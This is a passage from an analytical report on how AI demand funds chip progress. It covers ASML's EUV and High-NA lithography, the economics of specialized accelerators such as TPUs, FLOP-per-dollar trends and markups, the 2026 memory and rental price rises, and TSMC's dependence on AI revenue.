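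The program reduced this problem in three ways. The largest customers helped pay for the research. Their shares in ASML entitled them to part of its profits, including those from machines sold to their rivals, though they could vote only in exceptional circumstances. Intel also committed to ordering development and production machines in advance, reducing the risk that ASML would finish an expensive machine and find no buyers.

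### High-NA EUV

The newest machines, called High-NA EUV, use the same light but focus a wider cone of it. Tom's Hardware reports that they print about 2.9 times as many transistors per exposure and cost about $380 million. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) gives a price of up to $400 million, more than three times that of the 2010 machine.

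ASML shipped the first High-NA machine to Intel in December 2023. In July 2026, Intel became the first company to sell processors made with High-NA in large volumes, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel uses High-NA only for certain layers of some of its Panther Lake processors, and can also make those layers with ordinary EUV. In September, ten machines were running at four customers and three more were being shipped or installed, according to *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026).

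TSMC has been more cautious. It designed its nodes up to and including A14 to work without High-NA, and 张 reports that its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said adoption would depend on the machine's capability, maturity and cost. One drawback is that High-NA exposes only half as much area at a time as earlier EUV machines, so the largest chips need two exposures that line up almost perfectly. This affects AI accelerators, which are among the largest chips, more than phone processors.

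Masks twice as long would remove this limit. In September 2026, ASML (2026) and TSMC announced that they plan to have a pilot line for such masks by 2031 and to use them in production by 2033. TSMC also said it would start using High-NA in volume in 2030, with existing masks. It expects to need High-NA for more layers over time, mainly because AI applications require complex transistors. Samsung plans to use High-NA for memory by 2028, according to a separate ASML announcement (2026).

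ASML can now pay for much more research itself. It expected to spend about €1.2 billion on research in the last quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*. ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) show that it spent €1.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and €1.3 billion in the second, or about 14% of sales. ASML now spends nearly as much on research in one quarter as its three largest customers promised in 2012 to give it over five years.

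AI spending is paying for a growing part of extreme ultraviolet lithography. ASML's sales reached €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 56% from a year earlier. In *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, Gore-Langton (2026) attributes the growth to the AI boom. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, but customers keep increasing their forecasts of how many machines they will need.

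### Push, pull and the long lead time

The early history of EUV supports the technology-push view. Its mirrors came from research on X-ray imaging, and some of its first developers came from laser fusion. Government reviewers thought chipmakers would never need it. AI companies had no part in this early work, and the first product to use EUV was a phone. Later, customers badly wanted the machine and had plenty of money, but they still could not get a strong enough light source on schedule.

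From 1997 on, the evidence increasingly favors demand-pull. Nearly everyone who paid for development expected to use the machine or sell it, and probably no one else would have covered the cost. Only companies that expected to sell enormous numbers of chips had reason to buy machines at $120 million each. The influence of demand is even clearer with High-NA, because the machine already works and chipmakers are deciding whether it is worth the price.

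Because lithography machines take so long to develop, a fall in AI spending today would probably do the most harm to nodes many years away. ASML took 13 years to turn its EUV prototype into a commercial product, nine of them after the pre-production machine. If TSMC keeps to its schedule, High-NA will have taken more than six years to go from first shipment to volume use there. TSMC's A14 node, due in 2028, does not need High-NA, and the machines for the nodes after it already exist. Cuts to ASML's research would mainly threaten the larger masks planned for 2033 and the machine that follows High-NA, which would affect nodes from the mid-2030s onward.

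Chipmakers could cancel orders much sooner than that. If TSMC lost many of its AI customers, it could postpone High-NA beyond 2030 and use more exposures on its existing EUV machines instead, as the industry did with deep ultraviolet in the 2000s. Transistors would keep shrinking for a while, but each would cost more to make than with High-NA.

The same lead times would slow a recovery. If a ten-year halt to AI training began in 2027 and ASML stopped work on a successor to High-NA, renewed AI spending in 2037 could quickly pay for more High-NA machines, but the successor might still be a decade away.

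## Market size and the case for specialized chips

Whether anyone will pay to design a chip depends largely on how many buyers need what it does, because the design is useful only to them. By contrast, many kinds of buyer share the cost of a lithography machine, because it can help make any advanced chip.

For decades, designing a chip for one task was usually a poor investment, because general-purpose processors could soon do the task as well for less money. This changed after Dennard scaling ended. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) cites US government price data showing that general-purpose processors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 2000–04, 29% in 2004–08 and 8% in 2008–13.

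Designers also had a technical reason to specialize. Once power per unit of area began to rise, a chip would overheat if all its transistors ran at once. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) explains that designers responded by adding circuits for particular tasks and powering each one only when a program needed it.

### The break-even condition

Thompson and Spanuth model a buyer who can spend the price of one specialized chip on a series of general chips, each better than the last. The specialized chip starts out faster but never improves. It is the better purchase if

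speed advantage ≥ ((1 + g)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + g))

where g is the yearly improvement in general chips and T is the number of years the series would last. The right-hand side is the average speed of the series relative to its first chip. T depends on how much more the specialized chip costs:

T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (c × N))

Here m is the number of years the buyer keeps each general chip, F is the fixed cost of the specialized chip, c is the cost of making one chip of either kind, and N is the number of specialized chips sold. The 2 comes from an assumption that fixed costs double the cost of a general chip. With m at 4 years, F at $30 million and c at $50, the break-even volumes are:

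| Speed advantage | Chips needed if general chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed if they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The contrast between the columns is more reliable than the volumes. In a run of 15,000, each specialized chip costs $2,050, about 20 times as much as a general one, so the formula compares it with 82 years of general chips. A buyer who can split the work among many chips would instead buy 20 general ones at once. Compared with general chips bought at once, a specialized chip 100 times as fast pays off at about 3,000 copies and one twice as fast at 200,000, whatever the value of g.

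General progress would still matter because specialized chips take time to develop. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) puts the time needed to design, make and deploy an accelerator at two to three years. Over that time, general chips become 2.2 to 3.2 times as good if they improve by 48% a year, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as good if they improve by 8%.

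Rewriting software for a new chip adds to the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that this costs $11 per line of code, or about $500 million for a program the size of Microsoft Office. AI software is cheaper to move because most of its running time goes to a few operations, mainly multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers).

### A design cost spread over 10,000 or 1 million chips

AI accelerators cost far more to design and make than the chips in that model. Suppose a new accelerator costs $500 million to design and $10,000 to make, and the company could keep making its old one for the same $10,000.

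| Chips sold | Design cost per chip | Total cost per chip | Performance needed, compared with the old chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | 6 times |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 1.5 times |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $10,500 | 1.05 times |

With a million buyers' orders to fill, a 10% improvement justifies a new design. With 10,000, even a fivefold improvement does not.

A large market also pays for more frequent redesigns. Suppose engineers find improvements worth a fraction r of a chip's value each year, and the company sells n chips a year and replaces its design every τ years. Its yearly cost is the cost of design plus the value lost by selling chips that are, on average, half an interval out of date:

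yearly cost = F/τ + (r·τ/2)·c·n

The interval that makes this cost smallest is

τ = √(2F / (r·c·n))

If orders fall by three-quarters, the best interval between redesigns doubles. Chips would be more out of date on average, but each redesign would incorporate everything engineers had learned since the last one. That assumes they keep learning at the same rate, which is doubtful if the company has cut its design teams.

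### How AI got its own chips

At first, AI relied on chips whose development had been funded by sales to other buyers. AlexNet, the program that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, ran on graphics chips (GPUs) developed for video games. It got 16.4% of the images wrong, compared with 25.8% for the best program a year earlier. Thompson and Spanuth attribute its win largely to GPUs' ability to do many calculations at once. Nvidia's P100, for example, ran at about a third of the clock speed of an Intel server processor but did 3,584 calculations in parallel, compared with 28 for the Intel chip.

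As AI sales grew, Nvidia began to design chips for AI. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists 21 trillion operations per second for the P100 of 2016 and 125 trillion for the V100 of 2017, both with 16-bit numbers. The manufacturing process barely changed, so most of this sixfold gain came from new circuits that only multiply matrices. The A100 of 2020 reached 312 trillion, 2.5 times the V100's speed.

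Google's own data centers were a large enough market to justify a specialized chip. In 2013, Google calculated that if each user did three minutes of voice search a day, it would have to double its data center capacity. It designed the TPU instead, at a fixed cost that experts put at tens of millions of dollars. After Google announced the chip in 2016, investors put $1.5 billion into 45 AI chip startups within 18 months, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

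Volumes are now far above the break-even points. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google turn its designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. A $500 million design cost, spread over that quarter's shipments alone, would add $625 to the cost of each chip. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* reports that a single customer, Anthropic, committed to buying access to up to a million TPUs.

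Other cloud companies have followed. Amazon's Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium chip with help from outside design companies. Meta and Microsoft also have custom chips, but Epoch AI notes that they make far fewer than Google and Amazon. Meta has held talks about using TPUs, which makes sense because its own volumes are too small to support every chip design it needs. However, in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive describes growing shipments of chips for both Meta and OpenAI.

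A custom chip can pay off even if it is no faster than Nvidia's, because its owner avoids Nvidia's profit margin. Google claims that Ironwood, its 2025 TPU, costs it about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200 server hardware. Part of that claimed saving comes from avoiding the margin, so the figure overstates how much Google gains from better design.

Chip generations also replace each other quickly. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100, from 2022, brought in less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

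### Number formats and memory for AI

Google's engineers decided that AI needs a wide range of numbers more than it needs precision. A standard 16-bit number uses 5 bits for its scale and 10 for its digits. Google's BF16 format uses 8 bits for scale and 7 for digits, which gives it the range of a 32-bit number but only two or three significant digits, too few for accounting. Later TPUs added 8-bit numbers, and heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that the 2026 generation supports 4-bit numbers.

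That generation also has separate chips for training and for inference (running a trained model). According to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google sized the on-chip memory of the inference chip, TPU 8i, for the intermediate results that reasoning models store as they work. It also designed the network between the chips around these models. The training chip, TPU 8t, has more computing power and faster links for scaling up. Google had anticipated the growth in inference several years earlier, much as drug companies anticipated the aging of the baby boomers. Google later added two more versions, and 2026 was the first year it introduced four TPU systems, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

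Designing chips for inference can improve them in ways that arithmetic capacity doesn't measure. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

The TPU's basic design has changed much less than its parts. Jouppi and colleagues report that a diagram of the 2017 chip still describes every training TPU through Ironwood. Over that time, Transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, grew from nothing to 74% of Google's workload on these chips. This fits Dosi's account of how buyers influence a technology's trajectory.

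### How far specialization can go

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) argues that specialized chips will stop improving soon after transistors do, because there are a limited number of ways to arrange a calculation on a fixed number of transistors. The paper uses data on 2,613 processors to estimate how much of each improvement came from better transistors, and credits the rest to design and software.

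The performance per unit of area of Bitcoin-mining chips rose 510-fold between 130-nanometer and 16-nanometer versions. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and everything else a factor of 1.7. Video game frame rates on new GPUs rose four- to sixfold between 2011 and 2017, but the part not due to transistors ranged from a 5% loss to a 44% gain. Both comparisons start from chips that were already specialized, so they leave out the large initial gain from switching from a general-purpose processor.

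In a summary for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff say that AI was an exception because its returns to specialization were still rising. They expected those returns to shrink as the field matured, since designers can use each idea, such as moving to smaller number formats, only once.

Jouppi and colleagues reply that TPUs have got past this wall. The performance of a complete TPU supercomputer rose 3,600-fold between 2017 and 2025, but it also had 36 times as many chips and used 123 times as much power, so performance per watt rose 29-fold. Part of that gain came from better transistors and the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The gain shows that TPUs kept improving quickly, but not how much they would have improved without better transistors, which is what Fuchs and Wentzlaff asked.

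### Specialized chips on an older process

*Defying Moore* makes a stronger case for specialization, arguing that a specialized chip made on a 12-nanometer process could outperform Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 and 5-nanometer H100 on AI tasks.

The argument starts from how little smaller transistors help when a chip is waiting for data. Suppose arithmetic takes 64% of the running time, small operations that mostly involve waiting take 10%, and memory transfers take 26%. In the article's model, moving from 12 to 3 nanometers speeds up arithmetic 14.5 times and the small operations about 2.6 times, but leaves memory transfers unchanged. The total speedup is

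1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6 + 0.26/1) = 2.9

The usual expectation for three generations of Moore's law is a factor of eight.

The article then simulates a 12-nanometer design called Galileo, which moves data less than a GPU does. One version has 2.5 times the A100's performance on inference and 2.2 times on training, with a chip 41% smaller. A larger version has 1.4 times the H100's performance on inference but only 1.1 times on training.

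These chips exist only in simulation, which can miss problems that a real product would have. The two versions also have only 40% as much memory as the Nvidia chips, a serious drawback for large language models. The larger version is already about as big as a lithography machine can print, and it performs worse than the H100 at training BERT, an early language model, because the H100 uses 8-bit numbers for that task. Nvidia also designed the A100 and H100 largely for AI, so they aren't general chips in the way a CPU is.

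If the article is even roughly right, a delay to the next process node would hurt AI less than transistor density figures suggest, and a loss of chip design funding would hurt it more.

### Specialized chips and the cost of new nodes

Thompson and Spanuth feared that as buyers switched to specialized chips, fewer would remain to fund better general processors, which would then improve more slowly and lose more buyers. They noted that the fixed costs of chipmaking were rising by 13% a year and sales by only 5%. If those trends continued, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that going beyond 7 nanometers would be profitable.

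The industry has since reached 2 nanometers, and three companies still compete at the leading edge. Thompson and Spanuth expected specialized chips to stay mostly on older, cheaper processes. AI accelerators moved to advanced processes instead, so their buyers now help pay for processes that general-purpose processors also use.

### Direction and rate

AI demand influences both how fast chips improve and what they get better at, but the second effect is much easier to see. If AI companies stopped buying chips, phone and computer makers would still want denser transistors, but they would have little reason to pay for links between 9,000 accelerators or for on-chip memory sized for reasoning models. Phone makers, which have included small AI circuits in their chips since about 2017, would keep some AI design going. Design for data center AI is therefore the part of chip progress most exposed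 to a fall in AI spending.

If only training stopped, part of this market would remain. TPU 8t would lose its main purpose, but Google would still need TPU 8i to run existing models. It also uses TPUs to rank advertisements and search results. The two chips can do some of each other's work, so Google might keep developing one and drop the other.

New accelerators would keep arriving for two or three years, because companies would already have designed them. After that, redesigns would become less frequent and focus on larger improvements. But chip design could recover much faster than lithography, since a new accelerator takes a few years to develop rather than a decade or more. Designers could put several years of ideas into the first chip after a halt, though they would have to guess what the next AI models would need, whereas Google now designs its TPUs with the researchers who build its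 models.

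## Chip cost and chip price in AI computing trends

A better accelerator makes computation cheaper for AI companies only if its maker doesn't raise the price to match. Analysts normally calculate FLOP per dollar from market prices, so it depends on the seller's pricing as well as the technology:

FLOP per dollar = (FLOP / production cost) ÷ (price / production cost)

Engineers improve FLOP per unit of production cost. Sellers can change the markup, the ratio of price to production cost, within weeks. If a new chip does 50% more work at the same production cost and its maker charges 50% more, the FLOP per dollar that buyers get stays the same.

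The price of using AI models also reflects several causes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributes the decline to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms.

### The measured trend

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% in November 2026. Belrose estimated a doubling every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021, which is 32% a year.

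For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of all AI chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. This performance per dollar jumps when buyers move to a new generation. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation (B200, GB200 and GB300).

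| Chip | Performance per dollar in late 2025 (H100 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 | What customers pay |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | What customers pay |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | What customers pay |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | What customers pay |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | What Amazon pays its manufacturing partners |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | What Google pays its manufacturing partners |

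The TPU's large lead over the H100 comes mostly from using the H100's selling price instead of its production cost. In 2024, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin, the share of the price left after production cost, above 85%. The H100 would therefore score about 6 at production cost, level with the TPU.

The H100's score also rose by 25% between early 2023 and late 2025, although Epoch AI used the same specifications throughout. Its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and general inflation accounts for the rest of the increase in its score.

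### Number formats and memory

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision doesn't score higher. On this measure, the GB300 does about 200 times as much as the P100 of 2016 for 5.5 times the price. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar over nine years, or about 49% a year. But a buyer who moved from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers over that time would get up to four times that gain in operations per dollar, which is nearly 150-fold, or about 74% a year.

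Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts Epoch AI data on performance with 32-bit numbers, which modern AI training mostly avoids. The series therefore leaves out much of what AI companies have gained from lower precision. It also counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling.

Both measures use peak arithmetic speed and ignore memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits, does a third as much arithmetic per dollar as the H100. Buyers still spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. They had few alternatives, and the chip has plenty of fast memory, which helps it run existing models.

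### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the chip's production cost by part. The chip reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000.

| Part | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 GB) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Losses from failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
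| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts and assembly | about $500 | 8% |

Halving the cost of the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, would save Nvidia $450 per chip, or just over 1% of the selling price. Denser transistors therefore help buyers almost entirely by raising performance rather than by making the chip cheaper to produce.

Packaging losses are the least certain figure, ranging from $420 to $1,700. When a package fails its test, the memory and logic dies inside it are lost too. Epoch AI assumes that 65% to 95% of packages work.

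Even the $6,400 cost includes profits for TSMC and the memory makers, because it is based on what Nvidia pays them. It excludes Nvidia's research, but that explains little of the gap between cost and price. Nvidia spent 8.6% of its sales revenue on research in 2025, which would be about $3,000 on a $35,000 chip.

These prices imply a gross margin of around 80% on the chip. Nvidia's overall gross margin has been about 73%. It sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, whose other components probably have lower margins.

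### The price rises of 2026

Memory prices rose first. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that contract prices for two common types of DRAM were on track to reach about four and five times their levels a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026.

AI companies were buying more chips, and each chip needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. By May 2026, all three makers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

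Server makers then raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, to protect their margins. As a result, some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data center projects, which left fewer accelerators to rent as demand was growing. SemiAnalysis attributes that demand largely to AI agents, especially for programming, and to image and video generation.

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the market had expected it to fall, because Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. Instead, the amount of H100 computation a dollar could rent fell by 28% in five months. Rents for newer chips rose even faster. The investor Tunguz reports that one index of B200 rents went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later.

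Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracked the prices that cloud companies post for renting without a long contract:

| Release date of chips | Median hourly rent, October 2024 | Median hourly rent, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

Each median covers the chips companies offered that month, so some of the change comes from a different mix. The newest group, for example, includes a gaming card that is much cheaper to rent than a B200. Still, the rise is too large and too widely reported to come only from the mix.

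Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year reflects none of this, because the underlying series ends in 2025 and gives nearly every chip a single price for its whole life. Spending figures can mislead in the opposite direction. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft's planned capital spending of $190 billion for fiscal 2026 included about $25 billion for higher component prices. About 13% of the budget would therefore buy no additional hardware.

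### Higher prices now, lower costs later

A sudden increase in demand for memory chips can make computation more expensive at first and cheaper later. Memory makers need years to build new production lines, so supply is nearly fixed at first and the extra orders mostly raise prices and profits. Over several years, those profits pay for more factories and research, and larger volumes spread fixed costs over more chips.

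Packaging has already gone through part of this cycle. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four leading US designers of AI chips used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for the type of packaging they need. TSMC expanded that capacity during 2025, and the shortage eased. Memory is at an earlier stage. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

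Memory makers have often built too much in response to high prices. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, used the accounts of the American memory maker Micron to separate changes in markup from changes in cost. The two multiply:

1 + change in price = (1 + change in markup) × (1 + change in cost)

| Period | Markup, yearly change | Cost per transistor, yearly change | Price per transistor, yearly change |
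|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–95 | +14.5% | −24.6% | −13.6% |
| 1995–2001 | −14.7% | −45.0% | −53.1% |
| 2001–04 | +10.9% | −24.8% | −16.6% |

Price alone overstates how much chip progress sped up in the late 1990s. Prices fell nearly four times as fast as before, but costs fell less than twice as fast. Memory makers had added a lot of capacity by 1995, and the resulting glut cut their markups.

### The dispute over Intel's prices

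Economists have long used chip prices to judge how fast the technology is improving. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, warned that falling markups could be mistaken for technical progress. In 1998, about 12 percentage points of a 38% fall in her price index for Intel's processors came from a lower markup.

Quality-adjusted processor prices fell by 63% a year from 1994 to 2001, but by only 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. Aizcorbe and colleagues found no matching slowdown in technology. New manufacturing generations still arrived about every two years, and Intel's data showed that the production cost per transistor of its newest chips fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005.

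A larger discrepancy appeared between 2009 and 2013, when the official US producer price index showed processor prices falling by just 6% a year. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimated the decline at 42% a year and attributed the difference to a change in how Intel set its list prices. Intel cut the prices of all desktop processors introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but cut the prices of only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012 that quickly.

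The official index compares the price of each chip with the price of the same chip a period earlier. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300, then introduces one twice as fast for $300 and keeps the older chip's price the same. The index stays flat because neither chip has become cheaper, even though the price per unit of performance has halved. Nobody outside Intel knows whether large customers paid list prices for older chips or received private discounts.

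Byrne and colleagues instead compared different chips by their scores on standard speed tests, using prices from each chip's first year. For every pair of neighboring years, they estimated

log(price) = a + b × log(test score) + d × (1 in the later year, 0 in the earlier)

Here b measures how much buyers pay for speed, and d is the change in price for a chip of the same speed.

The economist Kenneth Flamm rejects Byrne and colleagues' result. In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020), he argues that the equation used to estimate quality-adjusted prices also needs features that affect production cost, even if test scores capture everything buyers care about. He simulated a market in which quality-adjusted prices fell by $10, and an equation that used only speed estimated a fall of $75. His own index, which uses detailed chip features, shows prices falling by only a few percent a year from 2010 to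 2014. Byrne and colleagues had also tried a version with chip features, which showed prices falling by 14% a year from 2009 to 2013. They distrusted it because it implied that processors had stopped improving, even though test scores kept rising.

Flamm also points to the export price of Korean DRAM, which fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2% a year until 2016. But by then three companies made nearly all DRAM, so higher markups may explain part of the change. His cost evidence is harder to dismiss. Figures that Intel published in 2015 imply that its cost per transistor fell by 14% to 22% a year between 2002 and 2014. That is much slower than the 35% a year in the data Aizcorbe and colleagues used, even in the years that both sets of figures cover.

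A simpler calculation suggests that the official index did miss a good deal of progress. In Byrne and colleagues' figures, test scores rose by about 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, while the average list price of new processors fell by 11% a year. Dividing performance by price gives about 45% more performance per dollar each year. Analysts calculate FLOP per dollar for AI chips the same way, so Flamm's objection applies there too. If a new accelerator carries twice the memory, part of its higher price pays for that extra memory, which FLOP per dollar does not count.

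### If demand for accelerators fell

Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, a smaller markup than Epoch AI's figures imply for the B200. A halt to AI training then reduces demand, and the price drops to $20,000. FLOP per dollar doubles without any technical progress. The seller would end production if the price stayed below $10,000 for long, so lower markups could raise FLOP per dollar fourfold at most.

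The price cut would also reduce the seller's gross profit per chip from $30,000 to $10,000, so even if it sold the same number of chips, it would have two-thirds less to spend on research and everything else.

The next table assumes that technical progress doubles FLOP per dollar every 2.5 years without a halt, and every 5 years if the halt slows research by half.

| Years after the halt begins | No halt, price stays at $40,000 | Halt, research at half pace, price falls to $20,000 | Halt, no technical progress, price falls to $20,000 |
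|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 2.3 times | 3.0 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 4 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 16 times | 8 times | 2 times |

For the first five years, a dollar would buy more computation with the halt than without it, even though research had slowed by half. A forecast based only on the research slowdown would not show this.

Cheaper chips would enlarge a hardware overhang only if someone bought them. If the price of accelerators halved, factories could not suddenly produce more, but AI companies could buy the same number for half the money. Their stock of computing power would keep growing at the old pace, while chipmakers would lose most of the profit that pays for research. If AI companies cut their spending by three-quarters, they would get half as many chips, and the stock would grow more slowly despite the lower price.

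Prices might also take a long time to fall. In a shortage like the one in 2026, a halt limited to training could leave the markup almost unchanged until chipmakers had filled other buyers' orders.

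## How much chip research depends on AI revenue

AI accelerators brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, while data centers now bring in 93% of Nvidia's. A collapse in AI spending could therefore severely damage Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and still leave TSMC, the leading foundry, with enough money for its next node. It is harder to judge whether TSMC would spend that money on research, because past slumps in chip sales were short and companies expected them to end.

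### AI's share of revenue

In mid-2023, AI processors accounted for 6% of TSMC's revenue, according to Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2*. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, forecast that the share would reach the low teens within five years, but it took only about one. TrendForce reports that AI accelerators' share was in the mid-teens in 2024, after their revenue tripled in a year. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei put the share for 2025 in the high teens.

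| Period | AI accelerators | High-performance computing, including accelerators | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2023 | 6% | 44% | 33% |
| 2025 | high teens | 58% | 29% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | roughly 20–40% (estimated) | 68% | 21% |

TSMC's high-performance computing category covers much more than AI, though news reports often treat the two as the same. According to SemiAnalysis, it includes even laptop chips such as Apple's M1. Accelerators made up only about a third of the category in 2025.

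The estimate for 2026 comes from two extreme assumptions. Accelerators brought in about 21% of third-quarter revenue if they grew only as fast as the rest of high-performance computing, and about 42% if they accounted for all of the category's growth since 2025. Their actual share is probably well inside that range, because Wei also described growing demand for networking chips and for CPUs to run AI agents, according to 张. Those chips depend on AI spending too, so AI's full share is higher than the accelerators' share.

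Given these figures, it was reasonable before 2023 to assume that chips would improve regardless of AI. Sales of phones and computers paid for nearly all of the manufacturing progress between 2006 and 2021, the years covered by Belrose's trend in GPU price-performance. That trend is much weaker evidence about a period in which AI supplies most of the growth.

TSMC's forecast suggests that its other products will keep growing. In January 2026, it expected accelerator revenue to grow by 55–59% a year from 2024 to 2029 and total revenue by about 25%. Accelerators made up 15% of revenue in 2024, so their share would reach 44–50% in 2029. All other products would grow by 12–15% a year and bring in about $140–150 billion in 2029, more than the whole company earned in 2025. However, some of that would come from CPUs and networking chips for AI data centers. TSMC has also since raised its forecast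 of growth in 2026 from nearly 30% to about 44%.

Nvidia depends on AI far more. In the quarter to October 2026, it reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion out of a total of $115.8 billion. Everything else, which the company groups as "edge computing", brought in $8.2 billion.

### Wafers, factories and machines

AI's share of TSMC's revenue from the most advanced wafers is higher than its share of the company's total revenue. Processes of 7 nanometers and below brought in 79% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 53% in the second quarter of 2023. If all accelerators use these processes, their estimated 21–42% of total revenue is equivalent to roughly 27–53% of advanced-wafer revenue. Even at the upper figure, other chips would account for nearly half of advanced-wafer revenue. The upper figure is probably too high, since TSMC earns some of its accelerator revenue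 from packaging rather than wafers.

Capital spending depends even more on AI, because foundries build factories for the growth they expect. TSMC spent $29.8 billion on buildings and machines in 2024 and planned $60 to $64 billion for 2026. If the whole increase is due to AI, AI accounts for about half of the 2026 budget. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang attributed the latest increase to strong demand, including from the new market for AI agents. He expected 70–80% of the budget to go to advanced processes.

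A change in growth therefore affects toolmakers' sales much more than their customers' sales. Suppose a foundry owns 1,000 machines and replaces 50 of them each year. If demand for its chips grows by 10% a year, it also needs 100 additional machines, so it orders 150. If demand then stops growing, its orders fall to 50. The toolmaker loses two-thirds of its sales even though the foundry is selling as many chips as before.

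ASML doesn't publish a figure for AI's share of its sales. It plans to increase capacity by 30%, which would let it make about 85 standard EUV machines in 2027, up from about 65 in 2026. Even if a halt only kept AI companies from increasing their chip purchases each year, ASML could lack buyers for many of those machines.

### Could other sales pay for the research?

Nobody can divide TSMC's research budget neatly between AI and other customers. Research on the A14 process benefits both phones and AI accelerators, and TSMC reports strong interest in it from makers of both. One can still ask whether the company could afford the same research without its AI customers.

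TSMC could pay for its research without AI revenue. If AI accelerators brought in 18% of its revenue in 2025, the company would have had about $100 billion in revenue without them. Its research budget of $7.9 billion would have been 7.9% of revenue instead of 6.5%. Without any revenue from high-performance computing, research would have been about 15% of revenue, close to the share ASML spends now. TSMC also held about $126 billion in cash and securities in September 2026, enough to pay for 16 years of research at the 2025 level.

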